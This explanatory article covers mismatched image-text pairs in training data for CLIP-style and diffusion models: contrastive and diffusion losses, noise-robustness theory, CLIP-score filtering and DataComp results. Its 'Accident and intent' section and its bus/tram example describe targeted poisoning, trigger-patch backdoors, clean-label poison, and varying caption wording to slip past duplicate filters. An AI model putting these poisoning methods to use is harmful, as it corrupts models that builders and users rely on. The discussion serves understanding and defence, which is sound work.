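# Mismatched text-image pairs as a data filter signal and as a poisoning method

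## How image-text models learn, and what counts as a mismatched pair

A mismatched pair is a training image with a caption that does not describe it. Two families of AI model learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Contrastive models, the best known of which is OpenAI's CLIP, place images and texts in one shared space so that a program can compare them directly. Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, generate an image from a written prompt. That is too many captions to write by hand, so the builders take them from the web. Many of these captions are wrong by accident, and anyone who can publish a web page can add wrong ones on purpose.

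### Where the captions come from

Most of these captions are alt text, the short text that a web author can attach to an image. Browsers show it when the image fails to load, and screen readers speak it aloud to people who cannot see the image. *LAION-5B* (2022) built one of the largest public collections from the image tags in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, keeping only images that had alt text. It discarded texts of fewer than five characters and image files under 5 KB, then filtered the remaining pairs by content. A cleaned re-release, Re-LAION-5B, holds about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). For CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million pairs by searching public sources for texts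 that contained one of 500,000 queries. They had looked at an older set of 100 million photographs and found that many "titles" were camera file names. When they kept only the images with a real English title or description, 15 million remained.

A lot of good alt text makes a poor caption. The web standards body W3C (2014) asks authors for a "functional replacement for the image", which depends on the image's purpose on the page. An earlier W3C draft (2012) gives the example of an icon that links to a print version, with the correct alt text "Preview the printed page." This tells a blind reader what the link does, but it does not teach a model what the icon looks like. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), an audit of a data filter, notes that other page authors write alt text for search engines. Many do not bother to write useful alt text at all. The accessibility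 organisation WebAIM (2025) checked the home pages of a million popular sites and found that 13.4% of images with alt text had questionable or repetitive text, such as the word "image", a file name or a copy of neighbouring text. This is only a rough guide to the mismatch rate in a training set, because a copy of neighbouring text may describe the picture well, and this kind of check misses a fluent sentence about the wrong thing.

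Captions go wrong to different degrees. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) gives "Image Not Found" as a web caption that is irrelevant to its picture, and "Italien - Ligurien" as one too vague to carry specific visual information. A caption can also be partly wrong, such as "a brown dog running in the snow" (an invented example) under a photograph of a brown dog running on a beach. Other captions are true but useless. *BLIP* (2022), which introduced a captioning model of that name, shows a picture of birds over a lake with the web caption "from bridge near my house". Theoretical work usually reduces these differences to a single number, the clean fraction η, which is the share of pairs in a dataset whose caption belongs to its image. This is convenient, but it means classifying every pair as matched or mismatched, even unclear cases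 like the bridge caption.

### The contrastive loss

A contrastive model has two encoders, one for images and one for texts. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, an embedding, scaled to length 1. Training takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every caption, N × N comparisons in all. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity (the inner product) of image $i$ and caption $j$. The model converts one image's similarities into shares that sum to one:

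$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ controls how sharply the shares favour the highest similarity. The loss is small when each image gives nearly all of its share to its own caption, and a mirror-image term asks the same of each caption:

$$L_{\text{i2t}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{ii}, \qquad L_{\text{t2i}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ki}/\tau)}$$

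CLIP averages the two terms. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces ALIGN, a similar model that adds them instead. The difference is not substantive.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, a dog, a bus and a bowl of soup, each with its right caption. The model is already decent, so every true pair has similarity 0.30 and every other combination 0.16 (invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic). At τ = 0.07, where Radford and colleagues started CLIP's training, the gap of 0.14 becomes 0.14/0.07 = 2, so the right caption has $e^2$, or about 7.39, times the weight of each wrong one. The dog photo's own caption therefore gets a share of 7.39/(7.39 + 1 + 1) = 0.79, and each of the others gets 0.11. The loss is −log 0.79, or 0.24, and it is the same for every pair and in both directions because the numbers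 are symmetric.

Now swap the captions of the dog and the bus in the dataset. The encoders have not changed, so neither have the similarities. But the loss now counts the bus caption as the right answer for the dog photo, and that answer has a share of only 0.11. The loss for the batch jumps from 0.24 to 1.57. How hard training pushes on each similarity follows from the derivative,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{i2t}}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ij} - \text{target}_{ij}}{N\tau}$$

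where the target is 1 for the stored caption and 0 for the rest. For the dog photo, in units of 1/(Nτ), the pushes are:

| Caption compared with the dog photo | Similarity | Share | Push, right captions | Push, dog and bus captions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.79 | up 0.21 | down 0.79 |
| Bus | 0.16 | 0.11 | down 0.11 | up 0.89 |
| Soup | 0.16 | 0.11 | down 0.11 | down 0.11 |

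The swap pulls the dog photo towards the bus caption and pushes it away from the dog caption, which is still in the batch and now counts as a wrong answer. It also pulls the bus photo towards the dog caption and pushes it away from the bus caption. The swap doesn't change the pulls and pushes on the soup pair.

A mismatched pair has a stronger effect on the model as training goes on. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that τ has fallen to 0.01 by the end of CLIP's training. With the same similarities, the correct batch then has a loss of practically zero and teaches the model almost nothing, while the swapped batch has a loss of about 9.3 and both wrong pushes are at almost full strength. A batch of three pairs is unusually easy, though. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, and among that many captions there will be close competitors, so the clean pairs also produce some loss.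 Some of those competitors may even fit the image, since two photographs of dogs can land in one batch and the loss will still treat each one's caption as wrong for the other. Because of this risk, Jia and colleagues cut their batch from 16,384 to 2,048 when they fine-tuned on small datasets.

### The diffusion loss and cross-attention

A diffusion model learns by removing noise. In the version that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, developed, and that became Stable Diffusion, an encoder first compresses the image into a smaller array $z$. Training then picks a random noise level $t$, mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into $z$ to get $z_t$, and has a network guess the noise from $z_t$, the level $t$ and an encoded caption $c(y)$. The loss is the squared error of the guess:

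$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here the model is trained to make the best use of the caption it is given, without comparing it with other captions or checking whether it fits the image. To generate a picture, a user supplies a prompt in place of the caption, and the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

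The caption enters through layers of cross-attention. Each location in the half-denoised picture produces a query vector, and each word (strictly, each token, a word or piece of one) produces a key and a value. In symbols,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with $Q$ computed from the picture, $K$ and $V$ from the caption, and $d$ the length of the vectors. A location compares its query with every key, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes in the words' values in those proportions. Researchers can read the weights as maps, one per word, of which parts of the picture draw on that word, as *Divide-and-Denoise* (2026) describes. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, count later versions of Stable Diffusion and competitors such as FLUX.1 as the same basic design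 at larger scale, though the individual layers need not be identical.

When the network trains on a noisy picture of a dog with the caption "a red bus", its error falls if the word "bus" helps it restore the fur and legs, so training adjusts the keys and values in that direction. Squared error is smallest when the guess is the average of the right answers, so a network that fitted its data perfectly would learn, for each caption, the whole mix of images that carry it. If one in ten images with the caption "a red bus" showed a dog, such a network would produce a dog for one in ten of those prompts. Real generators do not fit perfectly, and they carry over what they learn from one caption to another, so the actual rate could be above or well below one in ten.

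The noise level also matters. Buchanan and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which each class of image has its own region of space. When the noise is low, a denoiser can infer the class from the image, so it does nearly as well without the label as with it. It relies mostly on the label when the noise is high. This suggests that a wrong caption affects what the model learns mainly at high noise levels, where generation starts and the model determines what the picture will show.

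Some newer systems use both kinds of training. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) trains one model on a weighted sum of a diffusion loss and a CLIP-style loss.

### The CLIP score

Once someone has trained a contrastive model, its similarities offer a cheap test of whether a caption fits. The CLIP score of a pair is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

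$$\text{score} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses three. Let the image be $u = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and the caption $v = (0.5,\ 0,\ 0.87)$. Both have length of about 1, so the score is their dot product, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A worse caption at $(0.3,\ 0,\ 0.95)$ scores 0.18. *LAION-5B* used a cut-off of 0.28 for English text, which would keep the first pair and discard the second.

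A score of 0.30 is normal for a good match, even though the maximum is 1. In a sample from a pool of 128 million web images, Nguyen and colleagues found a mean score of 0.208 for the original captions and 0.251 for captions that a model had written for the same images. Differences of a few hundredths separate matches from mismatches. The same score can also mean different things depending on the scorer (the model used to decide which pairs to keep). Hong and colleagues report that keeping the highest-scoring 30% of one large pool meant a cut-off of 0.281 with one CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one.

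### Accident and intent

All of this applies equally to a caption that someone got wrong on purpose, because the loss has no term for intent. A single malicious pair can look just like a careless one, but an attacker's pairs all push the model in the same direction. Accidental mismatches mostly push it in different directions, as when one photo of a bus is paired with a line about soup and another with a file name. Accidents sometimes line up too, for instance when a site puts the same placeholder text on every picture, and Jia and colleagues drop any alt text that more than ten images share. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that the usual automatic cleaning steps exist to remove obvious label noise and were never meant as a security measure.

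Attacks differ in what makes the model err. In targeted poisoning, the attacker adds training pairs so that the model errs on an input or concept the attacker has chosen. For example, the trained model might label one particular photograph "basketball", and only the attacker has any reason to test that photograph. A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when a trigger is present. Carlini and Terzis use a small checkerboard patch as the trigger, and any image with the patch is then liable to get the attacker's label. In both cases, the model behaves normally on nearly all other inputs.

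Poisoned pairs also differ in how they look to a person. Dirty-label poison has a visibly wrong caption, such as a sentence about basketball paired with a photo of a dog, which a person would notice if anyone reviewed the pair. Clean-label poison looks correctly captioned but still teaches the model a wrong association, typically because the attacker has altered the image in ways that affect the model but that people can't see. A person would not call that pair mismatched, which is a problem for any defence that looks for mismatches. Both targeted poisoning and backdoors can use either type.

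Researchers take four broad approaches to mismatched pairs. Jia and colleagues tolerate them, arguing that the scale of a dataset "can make up for its noise". *LAION-5B* filters them, discarding pairs with low CLIP scores. Nguyen and colleagues object that such filters throw away 60% to 90% of the data, including good images, so they rewrite the captions instead. Carlini and Terzis treat mismatch as an attack, and found that as few as three poisoned pairs in three million could make one succeed some of the time. These approaches overlap. Jia and colleagues did some light filtering for their model, ALIGN, and Nguyen and colleagues got their best results at the 128-million scale by mixing original and rewritten captions, then filtering the mixture by CLIP score.

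## The view that large models can absorb mismatched pairs

The researchers who first trained image-text models on hundreds of millions of web captions knew that many of the captions were bad but thought it hardly mattered. Radford and colleagues built CLIP to close a gap in scale, which they saw as a crucial difference between earlier systems that learned well from loosely labelled photographs and the small experiments that had learned from captions. Jia and colleagues argued that scale could also make up for noise. To train their model, ALIGN, they followed the recipe for Conceptual Captions, an older, heavily cleaned set of about three million pairs, but left out most of the cleaning to "trade quality for scale". This gave them 1.8 billion pairs. A random sample includes the captions "file london barge race 2 jpg" and "thumbnail for version as of 21".

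ALIGN did slightly better than CLIP at naming the object in ImageNet photographs without training on them (76.4% against 76.2%). It did clearly better at finding the right photograph for a caption in the Flickr30K test set (75.7% against 68.7%). These scores show that a model trained on raw alt text can be very good, but they don't isolate the effect of noise, because ALIGN also had different encoders and 4.5 times as many pairs.

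### How much extra data the noise costs

A smaller experiment in the same paper bears on this more directly. Jia and colleagues trained the same architecture separately on random samples of their noisy data and on Conceptual Captions. The first two columns show how often the model ranked the right caption, or the right image, first on the MSCOCO test set. The third shows how often an ImageNet photograph's nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

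| Training data | Right caption for an image | Right image for a caption | ImageNet neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million cleaned pairs | 18.9% | 15.5% | 48.7% |
| 3 million noisy pairs | 8.1% | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| 6 million noisy pairs | 15.8% | 11.9% | 47.9% |
| 12 million noisy pairs | 23.8% | 17.5% | 51.4% |

At equal size, the cleaned data more than doubled the retrieval scores, so the noise does harm. But somewhere between two and four times as much noisy data matched the cleaned data, and the web contained about 600 times as much. Model size also mattered. Training on all of the ALIGN data instead of 10% raised this model's caption score from 52.0% to 55.4%, but raised a much smaller model's score only from 36.7% to 37.4%.

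*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), an audit of hateful content in image-text datasets, objects that nobody had repeated these experiments to see whether the ratios hold elsewhere. The comparison is also flawed because the two datasets differ in vocabulary as well as in their share of mismatches. Building Conceptual Captions involved replacing specific terms with more general ones, in addition to removing bad pairs. A cleaner design is to shuffle some of the captions within one dataset. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) did this within batches of 16,384 pairs, but its purpose was to compare two training losses, which a later section covers.

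### When random errors leave the best answer unchanged

The idea that a learner can ignore noise is much older than CLIP. *Label Noise* (2024) credits the simplest model of it to Angluin and Laird in 1988. Suppose an image belongs to class $k$ with probability $p_k$, and there are $K$ classes. With probability $\alpha$, someone replaces the true label with one of the other $K-1$ labels, picked at random. The probability of seeing label $k$ is then

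$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,p_k + \frac{\alpha}{K-1}\,(1-p_k) = \frac{\alpha}{K-1} + \left(1-\frac{\alpha K}{K-1}\right)p_k$$

The noise multiplies every class's probability by the same factor and adds the same constant. If the factor is positive, the most likely class stays the same, so a classifier that learns the noisy labels perfectly also gives the best answers for the true ones. *Label Noise* calls this property "immunity". The factor stays positive until the noise rate $\alpha$ reaches $(K-1)/K$, which is 50% for two classes and 99.9% for a thousand. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that, in the limit of infinite data, a classifier that estimates the noisy probabilities exactly is as accurate as possible below that threshold.

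A model's immunity to label errors depends on the errors not favouring any class. Suppose a hypothetical ambiguous photograph has a 0.6 probability of showing a dog and a 0.4 probability of showing a wolf. If 20% of the labels in each class flip, the probability of the label "dog" falls to 0.56, and "dog" is still the best guess. But if 30% of dogs get the label "wolf" and no wolves get the label "dog", the probability of "dog" falls to 0.42. The best classifier for these labels then answers "wolf", and training on more data with the same errors makes a model more likely to learn that answer.

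According to *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), the best classifier remains the best under label noise if and only if the noise leaves the most likely class unchanged for every input. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) shows that minimising the number of mistakes also tolerates error rates that vary from one image to another, if some classifier could get every true label right. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) shows that outside such special cases, when errors depend on both the image and its label, even the best learner has a worst-case excess error proportional to the noise level, and no amount of data removes it.

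Even harmless noise increases the amount of data needed. With two classes, flipping a share $\alpha$ of the labels multiplies the gap between $p$ and one half by $1-2\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the gap halves, and detecting it takes about four times as many examples. Flipping a quarter of the labels has the same effect as replacing half of them with coin tosses, which leaves a clean fraction of 0.5.

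Captions are not a fixed list of classes, but the argument carries over. Jia and colleagues themselves describe the contrastive loss as classification in which the text encoder supplies the labels. Let $R$ be how many times more often a caption occurs with a given image than it occurs in general. With endless data and a flexible enough model, the softmax loss from the previous section is lowest when similarity follows the logarithm of $R$. If a share $1-\eta$ of the images get a caption drawn at random from the whole pile, $R$ becomes

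$$R_{\text{noisy}} = \eta R + (1-\eta)$$

which rises whenever $R$ rises. At η = 0.5, a caption that was 1,000 times more common with this image becomes 500.5 times more common, and one that never went with it goes from 0 to 0.5. The ranking of the captions is the same as before.

### The cost in a linear model

Nobody has endless data, so the practical question is how fast a model gets close to the right answer. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, answer it for a simplified model, building on Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*. An image $x$ and its caption $\tilde{x}$ are lists of numbers, generated by

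$$x = Uz + \xi, \qquad \tilde{x} = \tilde{U}\tilde{z} + \tilde{\xi}$$

Here $z$ is a short list of $r$ numbers that stands for what the picture shows, and $\tilde{z}$ stands for what the caption describes. The fixed matrices $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ turn this content into $d$ image measurements and $\tilde{d}$ text measurements, and $\xi$ and $\tilde{\xi}$ are irrelevant detail. With probability $\eta$ the pair is clean and $\tilde{z} = z$. Otherwise $\tilde{z}$ is a random draw independent of the picture.

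The encoders are matrices too, $G$ and $\tilde{G}$, and their job is to find the directions in the data that carry content. The loss compares pairs as CLIP's does, but without the softmax. A penalty term stops the matrices from growing for ever. These simplifications make the problem solvable by hand, because the loss then depends on the data only through one matrix, the cross-covariance:

$$S_n \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\tilde{x}_i^{\top}$$

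The best encoders pick out the $r$ strongest directions of $S_n$, which a standard tool called singular value decomposition finds. So the effect of mismatched pairs on the model is just their effect on this average. The content has mean zero and unit variance, and the irrelevant detail is independent of everything else, so the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[x\tilde{x}^{\top}] = \eta\,U\,\mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}]\,\tilde{U}^{\top} + (1-\eta)\,U\,\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde{z}]^{\top}\tilde{U}^{\top} = \eta\,U\tilde{U}^{\top}$$

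The mismatched pairs drop out because their contributions average to zero. Suppose the content is a single number, positive for outdoor scenes and negative for indoor ones. In a clean pair, the image's number and the caption's number have the same sign, so their product is positive. In a random mismatch, an outdoor photograph is as likely to be paired with an indoor caption as an outdoor one, so the products average to zero. The remaining signal points in exactly the right directions for any η above zero, but its strength is multiplied by η.

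The weakness matters because a finite sample is never equal to its expected value. $S_n$ misses its target by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the misses do not shrink along with the signal, since a mismatched pair adds about as much scatter as a clean one. The error in the learned directions is roughly the scatter divided by the strength of the signal, or $1/(\eta\sqrt{n})$. Written out, with $\gamma$ and $\tilde{\gamma}$ for how small the irrelevant detail is in images and in text, the bound is

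$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{r\,\max\{d,\tilde{d}\}\,(1+\gamma^{-1})(1+\tilde{\gamma}^{-1})}{n}}$$

plus a smaller term of order $1/n$. It holds once $n$ is at least of order $1/\eta^2$ times the larger dimension. Nakada and colleagues proved the upper bound. Pareek and colleagues added a lower bound of the same order in η and $n$, by constructing cases in which training on all the pairs really does this badly. A cleverer proof therefore can't remove the $1/\eta$. A different procedure can improve on it, and they show that filtering does.

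Keeping the error fixed means keeping $\eta\sqrt{n}$ fixed, so the data has to grow by $1/\eta^2$. Starting from a million perfectly clean pairs:

| Clean fraction η | Pairs needed for the same error | Clean pairs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.9 | 1.23 million | 1.11 million |
| 0.5 | 4 million | 2 million |
| 0.2 | 25 million | 5 million |
| 0.1 | 100 million | 10 million |

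The last column shows that mismatched pairs, besides taking up space, increase the number of clean pairs the model needs. At η = 0.2 it needs five times as many as it would if trained on clean pairs alone, because it has to average out the scatter from the mismatched ones. Someone with a web crawl can still supply that much data, and a 10% mismatch rate requires less than a quarter more data.

In Jia and colleagues' table, the noisy data matched Conceptual Captions at between two and four times the size, which would correspond to a clean fraction between about 0.7 and 0.5 under this formula. That range is believable for raw alt text, but it is only a rough guess, because retrieval accuracy differs from the error in the formula and Conceptual Captions surely contains mismatches too.

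### Where the linear model may mislead

Pareek and colleagues checked their result on ten million synthetic pairs, lowering η in steps from 1 to 0.001. The error followed $1/\eta$ for most of the range but deviated from it at very small η. This deviation is expected because, with ten image dimensions and η = 0.001, the minimum sample size is of order 10 × 1,000,000, or ten million, which is all the data they had.

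Below that minimum a model may fail abruptly. Nakada and colleagues ran a small test with neural networks and a CLIP-style loss, using 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. A digit and a garment counted as a true pair if their class numbers matched, so every 2 was paired with every pullover. The researchers then deleted each true pair with some probability and added each false pair with the same probability. At probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the trained model's accuracy was 68%, 63% and 16%, where guessing would give 10%.

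Those probabilities add many mismatched pairs because there are nine times as many false combinations as true ones. The three datasets therefore have clean fractions of about 0.50, 0.31 and 0.21. A smooth $1/\eta$ law would raise the error by only half between the last two, but the model lost nearly all its accuracy. With so few images, it may have dropped below the minimum sample size. The data still contained the information needed to learn, since pruning the pairs with a clustering algorithm before training brought accuracy at the highest rate back to 66%.

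Two features of the theory probably make it too optimistic about CLIP. The first is that its linear loss weights every pair equally. Nakada and colleagues show that each training step with CLIP's own loss also works on a cross-covariance, but a weighted one whose weights depend on the model's current state. The previous section's arithmetic suggests that mismatched pairs get more weight late in training, so more of the scatter would come from them as training goes on.

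The other is the measure of error, which is applied to each encoder separately. It captures whether the image encoder has found the directions that carry content in images, and likewise for text, but not whether the two encoders agree. Pareek and colleagues point out that one can do well on this measure without any pairing, by analysing the images and the texts separately. But naming the object in a photograph from a list of written class names depends on the link between images and text, which mismatched pairs corrupt.

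### Slight corruption in diffusion models

*Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that a few mismatches improve image generators. To test this, they trained more than 50 models, some on ImageNet photographs with class labels and others on the three million captioned images of Conceptual Captions. They corrupted 2.5%, 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the labels or captions.

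In the main experiments, the researchers changed a label to a random other class or swapped the captions of two random images. They also tried changing labels only within a subset of the classes, and using captions that GPT-4 had rewritten with one of five levels of error. These rewritten captions are closer to the partly wrong captions found on the web. The models included one with the latent diffusion design behind Stable Diffusion, a transformer-based one, and a fast one distilled from Stable Diffusion.

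To compare the models, Chen and colleagues generated 50,000 images from each and computed about a dozen scores. The most familiar is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real images, so lower is better. The Inception Score is higher when each image clearly belongs to one class and the images together cover many classes.

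After 150,000 training steps, an ImageNet model trained with 2.5% of its labels wrong had a better FID (8.98 against 10.12) and Inception Score (175.8 against 170.2) than the model trained on clean labels. For models trained on captions, slight corruption also raised the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The advantage remained when the experimenters fine-tuned the models to follow outlines or segmentation maps. All the kinds of corruption helped at low rates. As the rate rose, nearly every score improved at first and then got worse. Chen and colleagues put the limit of "slight" corruption at 7.5%, though above that rate some scores, such as the Inception Score, could still be better than with clean data.

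Their explanation is that a little noise stops a model from copying its training set. They prove it for an idealised case in which each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points and the denoiser is linear. Trained on clean labels, this model generates a cloud with exactly the mean $\hat{\mu}$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the training images in that class. If random noise of size γ (a different γ from the one above) disturbs the numbers that encode the label, the model generates

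$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{\hat{\mu}}{1+\gamma^2},\;\; \Sigma + \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\lVert\hat{\mu}\rVert^2 I\right)$$

The centre moves slightly towards zero and the cloud gets wider, which makes the images more varied. It can also make them more accurate, because a finite sample tends to be a little less spread out than the distribution it came from, and the noise widens it again. The proof assumes that γ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of images in the class, and shows that the squared distance to the true distribution then falls by an amount of order $\gamma^2 d/n$.

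This result fits poorly with the claim that scale makes up for noise, because both the allowed noise and the gain shrink as the dataset grows. At the largest permitted γ, the guaranteed improvement is of order $d/n^2$, so ten times as many images per class make it a hundred times smaller. The theorem also concerns small disturbances to a label's encoding, which are much milder than captioning a photograph of a dog "a red bus".

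The experiments fit this reading fairly well. From the batch size and the number of steps, the ImageNet and Conceptual Captions models saw each image roughly 70 times, which leaves plenty of room for memorising. Chen and colleagues also found that corrupted models produced fewer near-copies of training images. The timing fits less well. The model with 2.5% corruption was slightly ahead of the clean one on both scores after 25,000 steps, slightly behind after 50,000, and ahead again from 75,000 on. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefit begins very early in training, when a model has had less time to memorise. They also compared corruption with ordinary ways of preventing overfitting, on the same kind of ImageNet model:

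| Change to training | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.44 | 138.5 |
| Dropout (randomly blanking parts of the label's encoding) | 8.67 | 145.8 |
| Label smoothing (sharing some of a label's weight among other classes) | 8.49 | 146.3 |
| Wrong labels, fixed in advance | 8.44 | 140.3 |
| Wrong labels, drawn afresh during training | 8.13 | 143.1 |
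| Gaussian noise added to every label's encoding | 6.91 | 180.8 |

Wrong labels did about as well as label smoothing and much worse than the method Chen and colleagues recommend, which adds noise to the encoding and leaves the dataset correct. So the mismatches seem to help as a crude form of regularisation, a general term for measures against overfitting, and developers can get that benefit without wrong captions. It is an open question whether any benefit remains for a model that trains on billions of images and sees each one only a few times. Chen and colleagues did not have the computing power to test this.

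Later studies give this view less support. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, studied captions written by vision-language models, which sometimes describe things that are not in the picture. They report that caption quality has a "profound impact" on the generator. *Corruption-Aware Training of Latent Video Diffusion Models for Robust Text-to-Video Generation* (2025) tests noise on four video datasets, but its text corruptions swap, add or replace words in an otherwise correct caption, as in "handing over atoii keys". Its results are therefore weak evidence about captions that belong to another video.

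*Moving Alphabet* (2026), a controlled study of text-to-video training, is the most useful of these because it separates damage to attribute accuracy from damage to pixel quality. Most generators use guidance, in which the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without at each step, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. Random mismatches make the two predictions more alike, so stronger guidance should undo some of the harm. After moderate corruption, it brought the accuracy of individual attributes close to that of a model trained on clean captions. Pixel quality did not recover at any setting, and guidance could not repair the damage from severe corruption. Captions that left things out did less harm than captions that were complete but wrong. These results are consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding at 2.5%, since that study also saw quality fall at higher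 rates, but they count against treating the finding as evidence that models generally tolerate bad captions.

### The assumption that mismatches are random and independent

The theory of absorption assumes that mismatches are random and independent of each other. Pareek and colleagues note that work in robust statistics usually assumes an adversary, but they choose random corruption because they think much of the misalignment on the web comes from automated scraping. Chen and colleagues also use random corruptions, even when they confine them to a subset of classes.

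When the errors agree with one another, the algebra changes. Suppose that in a share ρ of the pairs, images with feature $a$ come with texts that have an unrelated feature $b$. The expected cross-covariance is then roughly

$$\eta\,U\tilde{U}^{\top} + \rho\,ab^{\top}$$

and the second term does not average away. More data of the same kind estimates it more precisely, just as it does the first. If ρ is large enough compared with the true signal for some piece of content, the wrong association becomes one of the directions that the model learns.

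A high overall clean fraction can hide a concept whose captions are mostly wrong. Suppose a dataset has ten million pairs, of which 1,000 show a particular type of bus, and 600 of those have captions that call it a tram. All the other captions are right. The clean fraction is 0.99994, so the formula predicts almost no harm, yet most of the training captions for that bus are wrong. Doubling the dataset gives 2,000 pictures of the bus, with 1,200 captioned as a tram, so the share of wrong captions stays at 60%. This is the same problem as in the dog and wolf example, with captions in place of labels.

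Even arbitrary errors may not be independent, because they can be copied. A mismatched pair that appears on a thousand web pages counts a thousand times in the average, and the copies don't cancel one another. Jia and colleagues' light filtering removed some of these errors by dropping widely shared texts and any image with more than a thousand different texts. The main example of a model that absorbs noise therefore learned from data without the most heavily repeated errors, which are the least likely to cancel. These filters would miss the 600 tram captions if each were worded differently, and someone who wanted a model to call that bus a tram could write 600 different sentences.

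## The view that badly matched pairs should be removed

Jia and colleagues filtered the ALIGN data lightly, counting repeated texts but not comparing any caption with its image. Researchers who favour heavier filtering make that comparison with a trained model and discard the pairs that match badly. In controlled tests, this produces better models from the same pool of data, even though it discards most of the pool. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from removing mismatched pairs, because filters also change a dataset in other ways.

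### How CLIP-score filtering works

The filter computes each pair's CLIP score, the cosine of its image and caption embeddings, and keeps the pair if the score is above a cut-off. Builders set the cut-off as a fixed number or as a share of the pool, such as the highest-scoring 30%. A share is easier to carry over from one scorer to another, because two models can give quite different scores to the same pairs. Because the filter scores each pair independently, the work splits easily across many machines, but the filter cannot detect duplicates. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B.

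*LAION-5B* scored English pairs with an early OpenAI model, since OpenAI had not yet released its larger ones, and all other pairs with a multilingual version of CLIP. It removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26, about 90% of the original 50 billion. Of the 5.85 billion that remained, 2.32 billion were in English, 2.26 billion were in other languages, and 1.27 billion had texts too short or odd for a language detector, often the names of products or places. For the earlier LAION-400M, Hong and colleagues give a stricter cut-off of 0.3.

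Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, and builders of image generators still filter out pairs with low match scores. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025), which describes a newer diffusion model, used a different multilingual scorer and dropped pairs that scored below 0.20.

### The DataComp experiments

*DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for comparing filters on the same data. Comparing finished datasets can't show whether a filter works, because the datasets also come from different web pages. In the benchmark, entrants start from the same pool of Common Crawl pairs and use the same training code, so they compete only on which pairs they keep. The pool comes in four sizes, from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs, with larger models for the larger pools. The benchmark then tests each trained model on 38 tasks without further training.

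The amount of training is the same for every entry. At the largest size the model sees 12.8 billion examples, so someone who keeps the whole pool trains on each pair once, and someone who keeps 30% goes through those pairs about 3.4 times. The results at that size were:

| Pairs kept | Number of pairs | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.8 billion | 0.723 | 0.569 | 0.621 |
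| LAION's English filter | 1.3 billion | 0.755 | 0.620 | 0.636 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 0.764 | 0.588 | 0.650 |
| Top 30%, and image resembles ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 0.792 | 0.608 | 0.663 |

Keeping a random part of the pool never helped, so the improvement depends on which pairs the filter removes. Training on a well-matched pair three times helped more than training once on each of three pairs of ordinary web quality. These results are strong evidence against leaving a web crawl unfiltered, at least for someone with a fixed training budget.

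The evidence on whether scale makes filtering unnecessary is less clear. The top-30% filter added 2.6, 9.7, 11.9 and 4.1 percentage points to ImageNet accuracy, in order from the smallest pool to the largest. The smaller gain at the largest scale might mean that the largest model is less affected by noise. But accuracy was also much higher at that scale, which left less room to improve, and the filter still removed about 15% of the remaining errors.

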